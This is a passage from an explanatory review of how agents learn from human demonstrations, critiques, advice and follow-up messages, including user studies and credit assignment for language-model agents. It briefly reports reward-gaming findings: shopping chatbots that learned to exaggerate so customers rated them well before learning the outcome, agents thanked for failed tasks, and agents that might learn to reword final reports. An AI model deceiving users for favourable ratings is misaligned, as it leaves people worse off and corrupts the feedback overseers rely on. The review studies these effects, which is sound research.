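2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of its clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, in the way described earlier for Christiano and colleagues.
4. The agent practises with the predicted reward. It keeps the recordings in memory and continues to favour the expert's actions in the situations they cover.
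5. The annotator compares new clips, the reward model learns from them, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them before the agent began to practise. In most runs, the annotator was a program that chose the clip with the higher game score.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons did better than those trained by imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games, and played better than humans in two. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. The benefit was greatest in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough,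 was enough for a significant improvement.

Each kind of feedback also did harm in one game. Demonstrations made agents worse at the racing game Enduro, where the expert had played relatively poorly. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this damage in another version, which paired early clips with clips from the demonstrations and automatically marked the demonstrations as better.

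The results from Knox, Taylor and Stone suggest another possible reason to collect demonstrations before critiques. If the same person provides both, demonstrating first gives her a chance to learn the task before she judges the agent's performance.

### Several kinds at once

More recent work has tried to learn from many kinds of feedback together. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving:

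- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which show a better version of something the agent did
- descriptions, which give a score to a whole group of similar situations
- comparisons of two such descriptions

For each kind of feedback, a reward model learned from 10,000 examples, and a new agent then trained on the predicted reward. The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In each environment, at least one other kind matched or beat comparisons of clips, the usual choice in current research.

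The researchers then averaged the predictions of all six reward models. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen kinds would work better than all six. Combining feedback therefore mainly reduced the risk of choosing a bad kind, but did not do so reliably.

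Equal numbers of examples can require different amounts of effort, though. A rating takes one click, while each demonstration in this study lasted up to 50 steps of expert control. The descriptions came from an automatic grouping of situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult.

Larian and colleagues also combined demonstrations with comparisons, corrections or emergency stops, one at a time. In well-chosen environments, though, each kind of feedback alone already led to nearly optimal behaviour, so combining them could improve it only slightly.

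The takeover experiments discussed earlier had conflicting results on whether the demonstration or the critique matters more, so they give no general figure for the gain from combining the two.

Combining kinds of feedback also requires deciding how much to rely on each one, and the noise tests by Metz and colleagues suggest that this should depend on the kind. As errors increased, the models learned from ratings and comparisons agreed much less with the true reward. Those learned from demonstrations agreed with it less to begin with, but their agreement changed less. In *HalfCheetah*, moderate errors in the corrections even improved the final agent, perhaps because they kept the model from putting too much weight on tiny differences.

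How reliably a person gives feedback can be measured in advance. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants gave 25 demonstrations under time pressure and then 25 comparisons, all for goals the researchers had set. Because the researchers knew the right answers, a program could use such a session to estimate how far to trust each person's demonstrations and comparisons.

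### When each kind does better

Demonstrations and advice have the clearest advantage when the trainer knows what to do and can give only a few signals. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) compared how many labels agents needed from simulated trainers using demonstrations, good-or-bad labels, or relative feedback such as "more to the left", which indicates how to improve the last action without naming the correct one.

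For a four-legged robot walking to a goal, 50 to 100 labels from demonstrations were enough. Relative feedback took 350 to 500 labels, and good-or-bad feedback took almost ten times as many as relative feedback. Demonstrations probably did well because the robot could usually succeed by just heading for the goal, which is easy to learn from a few examples. In simulated billiards, where the right shot depends on the position of every ball, demonstrations did no better than the same number of relative labels. Good-or-bad feedback still took five times as many labels.

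The information in each label explains the billiards figure but not the walking one. In billiards, the program labeled a shot good if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. About 3% of random shots are that close, so a good-or-bad label carries roughly 0.18 bits, compared with about 1 bit for "left" or "right". This predicts a ratio of five or six. For the walking robot, the margin was 20 degrees, which predicts a ratio of only two. Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 relative labels themselves in under 40 minutes, so relative feedback also seems practical for people.

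Critiques can become about as useful as demonstrations once an agent is good enough to try sensible things. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) tested an agent that followed instructions from users, who approved or disapproved of its actions as it worked. Over five rounds, this feedback improved the agent about as much as human demonstrations did. The feedback was cheaper to collect because it came from people who were already using the agent. It also addressed the agent's actual mistakes, whereas a demonstration may cover things the agent can already do.

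Critiques also work well when a few serious mistakes matter much more than everything else. In one of Larian and colleagues' tests, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. When queries were chosen at random, emergency stops taught the agent better than comparisons between two routes did. Nearly all the stops came just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it. The teacher in this test always stopped the agent at the right moment, and stops from a person who reacted late would lose some of that advantage.

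If people can neither perform the task nor name the right action, they can only give critiques. Critiques are also the better choice when the available demonstrators play badly, as in Enduro. Knox and colleagues had expected critiques to require less expertise than demonstrations, but after their study they recommended that trainers be able to perform an unfamiliar task themselves, or watch someone else do it well, before critiquing it.

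## What teaching each way is like for people

Trainers who get frustrated or bored may stop before the agent has learned the task, so it matters how each kind of teaching feels to them.

### Twenty-four people, two agents

In the human trial in *Newtonian Action Advice*, Samantha Krening and Karen Feigh compared what giving critiques and giving advice were like for the trainer. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents on the Minecraft rescue task, one with advice and one with critiques, in random order. As in Krening's simulations, the critique agent used Advise, and both agents had the same underlying algorithm, so they would have performed equally well without human input.

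None of the participants were machine learning experts. The 2018 version of *Newtonian Action Advice* mentions a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran among them.

People taught both agents by speaking. They gave advice with four words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". They gave critiques in their own words, such as "That's great" or "That is a bad idea", and a program classified each remark as positive or negative. They stopped when the agent did what they intended or they no longer wanted to continue, and then scored the agent from 0 to 10 on five questions.

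People rated the advice agent better on all five measures, finding it less frustrating, clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond, better at the task and more intelligent. It also took less time to train, finished the task in fewer steps and earned more reward. The amount of human input did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26).

The paper gives p-values but no effect sizes. Krening and Feigh used paired t-tests for the ratings, the training time and the reward, and for such a test the p-value and the number of people n determine the test statistic t. A rough effect size is then

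$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d is the average difference between the two agents, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. For frustration, p = 0.0046 with 24 people gives t = 3.14 and d = 0.64. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 74% of people would find the critique agent more frustrating. The table gives the same estimates for the other measures.

| Measure | p-value | Estimated d | People for whom the advice agent would do better |
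|---|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | 0.0000003 | 1.44 | 93% |
| Speed of response | 0.000002 | 1.29 | 90% |
| Clarity about how it used input | 0.00001 | 1.12 | 87% |
| Intelligence | 0.0001 | 0.93 | 82% |
| Training time | 0.0008 | 0.79 | 79% |
| Frustration | 0.0046 | 0.64 | 74% |
| Performance, as rated by the trainer | 0.035 | 0.46 | 68% |

The ratings differed most on how quickly the agent responded and how clearly it used what people said. They differed least on performance, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for the study's nine tests. This is surprising because the difference in reward was so large. Perhaps people who kept going until the critique agent behaved well judged it by its final attempts, while the average reward included its early failures.

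### What the trainers could see

*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Feigh and Krening on the same research, quotes some participants' explanations of their scores. One did not understand how the critique agent would use the input. Another felt "powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. People thought the advice agent was more intelligent because it did what they told it, learned quickly and needed little effort from them.

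A trainer using Advise sees little effect from her feedback, because Advise stores each label for the square where the agent acted. If the agent moves right and she says "good", it is already on the next square, where the label has no effect. She sees a result only when the agent returns to the earlier square, and even then it may not repeat the praised move. The advice agent goes right as soon as she says "right". *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?*, a 2018 Georgia Tech news article about the research, similarly attributes people's preference for the advice agent to being able to see it adjust while they taught it.

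The trial therefore changed both whether feedback concerned the next action (advice) or a past one (critique) and how compliant the agent was, meaning how reliably and how soon it visibly did what the trainer asked. An agent that learns from critiques could comply better than Advise does, for example by stopping as soon as the trainer says "bad" or by continuing in the same direction after "good".

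Some of the frustration would remain however responsive the agent was, because a critic can't keep it out of the pit the first time.

Krening and Feigh also warn that an agent with its own reward may follow a person's instructions at first but eventually do whatever earns the most reward. In the rescue task, a critique agent could gradually abandon the slightly longer route around the radiation, even if its trainer had praised that route. The advice agent would keep following its stored advice.

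The two agents also needed different language software. The advice program had to recognise four words, while the critique program had to transcribe whole sentences and then classify them with software trained on film reviews. That software could easily misclassify a remark like "You're wasting time", one of the paper's examples, and each such error would make the agent seem to ignore its trainer.

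People may also have preferred the advice agent because it performed better. Krening and Feigh note that participants did not mention training time or reward when explaining their frustration. But one participant called the advice agent more intelligent partly because it had completed the task several times, so its success probably affected at least that rating.

### The same advice with different compliance

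Feigh and Krening's next experiment used only advice. Another 24 people without machine learning experience each trained four agents, often for about four minutes per agent. One agent followed each instruction for one step, and another followed it for five. The third followed instructions only sometimes, and the fourth waited two seconds before following them. The trainers could see the whole map and usually knew the best route.

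The five-step agent got the best ratings overall. The delayed agent was the most frustrating and got the lowest ratings for speed of response, clarity and intelligence.

In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues tested similar agents in a Minecraft maze that trainers could only partly see. Novices used the arrow keys to guide the agent to a character near the end of the maze. The unreliable agent had a 60% chance of following each instruction, and the delayed agent waited two seconds before taking the advised step. The first study had 24 participants. The second had 30 and added water, which ended the attempt with a penalty if the agent entered it.

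| Task | People | Agent with the worst ratings | Ratings of the two-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map fully visible, with hazards | 24 | Two-second delay | Most frustrating |
| Maze partly hidden, no hazards | 24 | 60% compliance | Similar to the agents that responded at once |
| Maze partly hidden, with water | 30 | 60% compliance | Least frustrating |

The clearest comparison in the maze is between the 60% agent and the one-step agent, because they used the same learning algorithm, unlike the five-step agent. People taught these two agents in the same way, with the same keys, but found the 60% agent much more frustrating and less intelligent. So compliance can greatly change people's experience even when the kind of feedback stays the same.

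It also makes compliance a plausible cause of much of the gap between advice and critiques. In the earlier example, an agent that used Advise repeated an action about 57% of the time after one "good", close to the 60% that people disliked in the maze. Feigh and Krening compare their unreliable agent to this way of learning from critiques. But none of the follow-ups included a critique agent, so they can't show how much the gap would shrink if a critique agent complied as well as possible.

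The 60% agent also took more steps and earned less reward, so its poor ratings may partly reflect its failures. But people evidently didn't judge the agents by results alone. In the maze with water, the delayed agent took much longer to train than the one-step agent and did somewhat worse, yet people found it the least frustrating of the four.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the pause gave trainers time to decide what the agent should do next. That would explain why its effect depended on the task. On a fully visible map, people already knew what they wanted to say, so a pause only made them wait. In a half-hidden maze with water nearby, they needed time to look and think. The delay was also completely predictable, unlike the 60% agent's behaviour.

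At the end, participants explained in writing why some agents were more frustrating than others. In the maze without water, 67% mentioned whether the agent followed advice, and 33% mentioned how quickly it did so. In the maze with water, the figures were 50% and 47%. In this second group, 27% mentioned randomness, which nobody in the first group mentioned.

### Feedback without a learning agent

If critiques are frustrating mainly because the agent doesn't visibly respond, people should mind them less when there is no agent to respond. A study by Koppol and colleagues fits this prediction. They recruited 144 people online, half for a lunar lander game and half for captioning images. Everyone tried four kinds of feedback and answered five questions with each.

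In the lander game, people could:

- fly the lander themselves
- give a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- choose the better of two recorded flights
- mark the best part of a recorded flight with a slider

The researchers had made the recordings by hand, so no agent learned from the feedback or failed to follow it.

The effort and frustration people reported did not differ significantly between flying and giving recordings a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Judging is therefore not always more unpleasant than demonstrating. But the recordings removed the time pressure of judging a moving agent as well as the agent's response to feedback, so the study can't show that the missing response made the difference.

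People found marking the best part of a flight more frustrating, more needlessly complicated and harder to use than the other three kinds of feedback, and it took them the longest. With this kind of feedback, the trainer does part of the credit assignment by hand, so a learning program would have less to work out.

Koppol and colleagues also measured effort indirectly. While giving feedback, people had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, and a slow response suggested that the main task was taking their attention. In the lander game, people responded more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so demonstrating may have demanded more attention than they noticed. The measure is doubtful because in the captioning task people responded fastest while giving the kind of feedback they rated hardest. The researchers suggest that this feedback took so long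 to give that people had more chances to watch the circle.

People's favourite kind of feedback depended on the task. In the lander task, participants ranked flying the lander themselves first, followed by comparing two flights, giving a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and marking the best part of a flight. They ranked comparing two flights above judging one, even though it took longer and left them less confident in their answers. In the image task, participants preferred judging a caption to writing one.

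These preferences come from very short sessions. People might enjoy flying a lander five times but not for an hour. The study also didn't measure whether an agent could have learned anything from the answers.

### Accuracy and engagement in Mountain Car

Bignold and colleagues looked at how often and how accurately people taught. Ten university students gave the Mountain Car agent advice and ten others gave it critiques. They had 500 milliseconds to press a key at each step and could lengthen or shorten this window by 25%. Each person taught for one episode, stopping when the car seemed to have learned or they got tired of teaching.

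Advisers gave input on more than twice as many steps as critics did, and on almost twice as large a share of the steps available. Their input was also about twice as accurate, as measured by whether it agreed with the known best policy for the state in which it arrived.

The critics were half as accurate as the advisers, so they were right at most about 50% of the time, which is no better than flipping a coin on a yes/no question.

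Bignold and colleagues suggest that the main cause was latency, which does less harm to advice than to critiques in Mountain Car. If someone presses a key too late, the program applies the input to the next step.

A rough calculation shows that late critiques could produce most of the gap. Suppose a critic judges perfectly but always presses the key one step late, and the untrained agent picks at random among three actions, one of which is right. Her critique then counts as accurate if the action she judged and the next one are both right (1/9) or both wrong (4/9), which happens 56% of the time. If only half of her critiques were late, 78% would count as accurate. Latency alone therefore explains the result only if nearly all of the critiques were late.

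The pattern of errors also points to latency. Advisers made most of their mistakes near the point where the correct action changes, as one would expect if they knew what to do but pressed the key late. Critics' mistakes were spread across all kinds of states. Bignold and colleagues also mention that advising may be easier in this task, because an adviser can follow a rule, such as pushing the way the car is moving, while a critic has to check what the agent did each time.

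If latency is the main cause, the critics may have been much better judges than their scores suggest, because the program had no credit window like TAMER's to match a keypress to earlier steps.

On average, 66% of a person's critiques were positive. The lowest figure for any person was 57%, so everyone praised more than they punished. Bignold and colleagues see this as the same bias towards praise that earlier studies found. A majority of positive critiques doesn't prove bias by itself, though, since an unbiased person would also mostly praise an agent that mostly acts correctly.

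Compared with critics, advisers also thought the agent followed their input better. The car took an advised action on the next step, while a critique only added 1 to the reward or subtracted 1 from it. Advisers may therefore have been more engaged because they saw the car follow their advice. Most people in both groups were still happy with how much time they had spent with the agent.

Because the sample was small, Bignold and colleagues counted any result with a p-value up to 0.1146 as significant. This is exactly the p-value for the difference in how well people thought the agent followed them, which suggests that the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, that difference is not significant, and neither is the difference in the share of steps on which people gave input (p = 0.11). The difference in the number of steps with input is still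 significant (p = 0.037), and the accuracy gap (t = 14.6) would pass any common threshold.

People also taught very little, giving input on about nine steps on average across both groups, so a typical critic probably gave around six critiques. The study is therefore better evidence of how people begin to teach than of how they would behave over a long session.

### Why people give less feedback over time

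Trainers often give less feedback as time passes, but, as with Cobot's users, it's hard to tell whether they are tired or satisfied.

The maze experiments offer a better test because each person trained four agents in turn, and every agent started untrained. If people gave less advice only because an agent had learned enough, they should have given each new agent as much advice as the last. In the maze without water, people gave less advice to the agents they trained in the second half of the session. (The paper reports an F-value of 0.25 for this effect, which doesn't fit its p-value of 0.003. The paper's other figures imply an F-value of about 9.2, which fits.) Srivastava and colleagues conclude that people had become tired or had lost interest.

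Practice is another possible explanation, since someone who has solved the maze twice may need fewer instructions to guide an agent through it. The 60% agent was an exception, because people gave it as much advice late in the session as early on. Srivastava and colleagues think its unpredictable behaviour kept people engaged. But people did not enjoy it, and they may have kept giving advice only because they had to repeat instructions the agent had ignored. Measuring engagement by keypresses alone would probably give this agent a high rating.

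In the maze with water, the order of the agents had no significant effect on the amount of advice (p = 0.08). Perhaps people stayed attentive because a mistake would end the attempt.

Repetitive questions can also wear people out. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which an agent kept asking its teachers for input. Some teachers said they lost track of what they were teaching or had to "turn their brain off". Critiques and one-step advice don't interrupt people with questions, but they can require the same small decision repeatedly. Advice that lasts for several steps should reduce this burden. The five-step agent did need the least advice of the four agents in both tasks with hazards, but not in the maze without water, perhaps because people kept interrupting its five-step runs to change direction.

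People teaching the car in Mountain Car gave input more often in the extreme states that it reached only after it had learned to drive well. Bignold and colleagues think teaching was easier there because the car behaved sensibly. If so, critics may be least active early in training, when their help would be most useful.

### Guiding as well as judging

Some of the frustration in Krening and Feigh's trial came from limits on what people could tell the agent. One person wanted to help the critique agent by giving it more complex advice. Sophie's trainers had also wanted to guide the agent, not just judge it.

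Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, gave people separate controls for such purposes. People without robotics expertise taught a real robot arm, mainly by saying which of its movements they preferred. The researchers chose preferences as the basic form of feedback partly because an earlier study had found that people could compare two movements more easily than score them one at a time. To score consistently, a person has to remember how she scored earlier movements.

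People could also:

- mark a movement as a guide for later ones
- mark a movement as one to avoid
- demonstrate the movement by hand
- make the robot experiment more or less
- change its speed
- send it back to an earlier version of the movement

Marking a movement as a guide is still a critique, because it judges something the robot has already done, but the program responds to it strongly. Normally, the program multiplies the scores of older movements by 0.9 when a new one arrives, so an old score loses half its weight after about seven movements. When the person marks a guide, the program halves the older scores at once, and the robot's next movements stay close to the one she marked. She sees the effect of her judgement almost immediately, so this control avoids much of what people disliked about the critique agent in Minecraft.

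Beierling and colleagues report that a robot learned better when people could combine different kinds of feedback. They also report that people found some controls more useful than others, and that certain controls directly affected how well the robot learned.

Extra controls can also make teaching harder. Koppol and colleagues expected feedback to become harder to use as the number of possible responses grew, and they found this for judgements but not for demonstrations. A person with seven ways to respond to a movement has to choose among them as well as judge the movement. Sophie's case suggests that people are likely to keep using extra controls only if they can see what each one does to the robot.

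## Feedback for language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent works by writing text. At each step it can write out reasoning and call a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, and then it reads the result. People can respond to it in ordinary sentences, so they don't need a separate control for each kind of feedback.

Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to turn a folder of British sales records into a chart, and the agent takes 50 steps. At step 12 it reads the date 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. Its other steps are sensible, but the chart is wrong. The table shows six ways the user could respond.

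| Response | Kind | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A rating: 2 out of 5 | Critique | What was wrong, which step caused it and what to do instead |
| A complaint: "The March figures are wrong" | Critique | Which step caused it and what to do instead |
| A written critique: "You read the dates the American way" | Critique | How to avoid this with other records |
| An edited script that reads the dates correctly | Demonstration | Why she changed those lines |
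| A worked example: the script she wrote for last year's chart | Demonstration | Which features of the example matter |
| A next step: "Look for a number above 12 before you choose a format" | Demonstration | When else to do this |

The next step is a piece of action advice. To prevent the mistake with it, she has to be watching at step 12.

A person's reaction time hardly matters for language-model agents on long tasks. The agent stops and waits for a reply, so the person's message refers to the same piece of work whether it takes two seconds or an hour to write. But that work can be very long. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On a set of software tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon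 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

A time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Even so, a single verdict at the end may cover hundreds of steps.

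### One complaint about fifty steps

If the user objects to the finished chart and her objection counts as −1, the program could divide that −1 among the 50 steps in at least three ways.

| Rule | Step 12 (the mistake) | Step 50 (the final report) | Each other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the last step | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Equal shares | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| All to the step that a written critique names | −1 | 0 | 0 |

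Assigning all the blame to the last step fails however often the user complains, because the earlier mistake never receives any. The agent might instead learn to word its reports differently. Dividing the blame equally among all the steps assigns some to the mistake, but 98% goes to steps that were fine.

The third rule requires the user to say which step was wrong, not only that something is wrong. If she names the right step, the agent learns only about that step. If she sees the error in the chart and blames step 40, where the agent drew the chart, a harmless step gets all the blame. Still, a user who names the right step half the time gives it 0.5 of the blame on average, 25 times as much as it would get if all steps shared the blame equally. But her mistakes may be consistent. If she always blames the drawing step, the agent will learn to avoid a good way of drawing charts.

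Most current training for such agents uses a version of equal shares. In the usual set-up, which *Self-Credit* (2026) follows, the agent takes a number of turns, gives a final answer, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 for that answer alone. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, attempt i gets the credit

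$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

where R̄ is the average reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Every step in the attempt receives this same number. As *ProCAP* (2026) points out, this rewards harmful steps in successful attempts and punishes useful steps in failed ones.

Comparing attempts can correct some of these errors. Suppose the agent tries the chart task eight times, misreads the dates in four attempts, and fails only in those four. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Summed over the eight attempts, a step that occurs in all of them gets zero, misreading the dates gets −4, and reading them correctly gets +4.

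Chance can still distort the feedback on steps that occur in only some attempts. Suppose the agent makes a harmless backup copy in four of the eight attempts, chosen at random. The probability that at least three of those four attempts fail is 17/70, or 24%, and the backup then gets a negative total. If the task has 20 such harmless options, the agent will be punished for about five of them on average.

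More attempts would reduce these errors, but each one needs a verdict. A program can check thousands of answers automatically, whereas a user usually sees one attempt and judges it once. If all the attempts in a group fail, or if there is only one, the formula gives no credit. An agent that learns from users therefore needs to compare each attempt with something else, such as the verdicts on earlier tasks.

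### Judging the result or each step

People could avoid much of this problem by judging every step. Early experiments with this approach used mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that judging only the final answer led to about as many correct answers as judging the steps, and needed less labelling. But some form of step-level feedback was necessary to make the reasoning reliable. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained one model on people's labels for individual steps and another on whether the final answer was right. The model trained on step labels was better at picking out correct solutions.

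Steps in a mathematical solution are fairly easy to judge because a reader can check each one against the lines before it. But step 12 of the chart task looks reasonable unless the reader knows where the records came from. Judging steps also takes time. At 30 seconds per step, the user would need 25 minutes to read a 50-step session whose result she could judge at a glance.

Recent methods therefore mostly try to infer each step's credit from the final outcome. *TRACE* (2026) adds credit for useful progress at each turn, so that an agent can learn from a failed attempt. *AgentOPSD* (2026) keeps a running estimate of whether the attempt will succeed, and credits each turn according to how much it changes that estimate. The estimate is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the date mistake lowers the chance of success from 80% to 30%, the log-odds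 fall by about 2.2, from 1.39 to −0.85. A routine step that leaves the chance at 30% doesn't change the log-odds. A good estimate is hard to make, and if it doesn't fall when the date mistake happens at step 12, the method will wrongly penalize whichever later step reveals the mistake.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, *AgentOPSD* outperformed GRPO with both sizes of model tested. But finer credit isn't always better. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons between single steps are noisier than those between whole attempts. Its method combines the two, weighting them at each step by how improbable the model's own response was. This method had the highest average success of those compared on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

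The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also describes methods in which another language model judges each turn. One alternative derives credit for each turn from the outcome, without a separate judge. In tests on tutoring and recommendation, it did about as well as specially trained judges and used much less computation.

These methods could in principle divide up a user's verdict in the same way. But ALFWorld and WebShop score every attempt automatically and consistently, while users often say nothing and are sometimes wrong when they do comment, so gains on these tests may not carry over to human feedback.

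### Rating an answer before its consequences are known

A user may also judge too early. She might thank the agent for the chart and discover the mistake a week later, when her stock runs out. Waiting a few more seconds for her feedback would allow for her reaction time, but it wouldn't give her long enough to discover the mistake.

The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained learned to exaggerate because customers judged them before finding out what they had bought. The argument for showing customers the outcome first compares two estimates of how well things will turn out:

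$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\,\sim\,\text{user's belief}}\left[U(s)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\,\sim\,\text{simulator}}\left[U(s)\right]$$

Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether the television has an 8K screen, and U(s) is the benefit the user can expect if s is true. The chatbot can raise the first estimate by making the user believe something false, but it can't raise the second this way if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot's words still affect what the user buys, but not whether the product has the feature she needs.

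Besides shopping, Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on restaurants and online courses, using 11,000 simulated comparisons between conversations for each subject.

Two hundred people then tested two of the finished shopping chatbots. One had learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after a simulated outcome. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep or return it, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

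| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little an immediate rating can reveal. People rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Collecting more of these ratings would not have exposed the difference. A person's first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out for the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, though it did for the other chatbot.

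The gaps in the later measures are large, but the study covered only ten scenarios and used replies written in advance. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since a product either has a feature or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with several stages would need more elaborate simulations. It would be much harder to simulate the effects of a mistake in a large program over the following year.

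Some users never find out whether an agent completed their task. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small customer-service agents on the reactions of simulated customers, who could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. A separate model read each reaction and selected the attempts that the customer seemed to approve of. It interpreted the reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

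### Examples and edits

A person who writes an example doesn't have to predict whether someone else's answer will serve her purpose, but she must know what a good answer looks like and spend time writing one. Language-model training commonly starts with examples to imitate and then uses preference comparisons, the order Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari games.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) tested how far a few examples can adapt a model to one person. Its method, DITTO, treats the user's examples as better than anything the model writes, so each example can produce many preference comparisons without the user judging any answers.

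In a user study, people chose email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and wrote example emails. They later compared emails from five methods on new tasks. DITTO's emails won 68.8% of their comparisons. Ordinary imitation of the examples won 55.5%, and putting the examples in the model's instructions won 51.6%. Emails generated from instructions that participants wrote and revised until they were satisfied won 46.9%. A model with neither examples nor such instructions won 27.3%.

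In the study, people found it easier to show their style than to describe it. None of the five methods learned from ratings or from users' own preference comparisons, so the study doesn't show that examples teach better than judgements. Writing an email is also a single-step task, and examples of a 50-step task would take far longer to write.

Editing the agent's answer usually takes less work than writing one from scratch. The edit provides a better answer, a comparison with the original, and the location of the change. If a user corrects three lines of a 200-line script, the learning algorithm can attribute most of the feedback to those lines. It can't safely treat the other 197 as approved, because the user may not have read them. It also has to work out which of the agent's steps produced the three lines, because the edit only shows where they are in the finished script, which several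 steps may have changed.

In Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the agent could use a user's complaint to produce its own example. It tried the task again with the complaint as a hint, and if the user seemed to approve of the second attempt, the agent learned to imitate it and to prefer it to the first. The user doesn't have to write a demonstration, but the method depends on interpreting the user's second reaction correctly.

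### Learning from the next message

Most users don't stop to rate an answer or write an example, but many send another message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use that message to assign credit to each word, or part of a word, in the previous answer. They show the model the user's next message and ask how likely it would now be to write the same answer. For the conversation x, the answer's i-th token yᵢ (a word or part of one) and the next message o, the credit is

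$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where y₍<i₎ stands for the part of the answer before that token. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and repeats that she wanted only one word. Suppose the model originally gave the extra words a probability of 0.5, and gives them 0.05 after seeing her complaint. Their credit is log(0.1), or −2.3. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its credit is +0.12. The program therefore penalises the unwanted words and keeps the answer.

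In the chart task, this method could pick out step 12 without anyone numbering the steps. If the user writes that the agent read the dates the American way, the model becomes much less likely to make that assumption again. The later steps remain about as likely as before, because they follow sensibly from the assumption. "This is wrong" would help much less, since the model would have to infer what she meant. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on ordinary conversations, where each message follows a single answer.

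Researchers trained several models on about 50,000 replies and follow-ups from 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on mathematics and coding. The researchers think the method works best when the model can reliably interpret what users write.

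The follow-ups were essential. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models had written many of those answers, and an earlier analysis had found some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

### How follow-up messages are misread

A user's follow-up message isn't always feedback. A user who has received a chart might write "now make it blue" because the colour was wrong or because she is ready for the next step. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that, on average, people who give feedback are trying to get a better answer. It also lists exceptions: the model may misunderstand the message, the message may only move the task forward, or the user may have changed her mind.

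Messages with no connection to the previous answer seem to do little harm. When a user followed a request for an email with an arithmetic question, Kleine Buening and colleagues' formula gave nearly zero credit to every part of the email. Mixed messages are harder. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them into three groups:

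- requirements that any correct answer must meet, such as a factual correction
- optional preferences that suit this case, such as explaining an idea with a kitchen analogy
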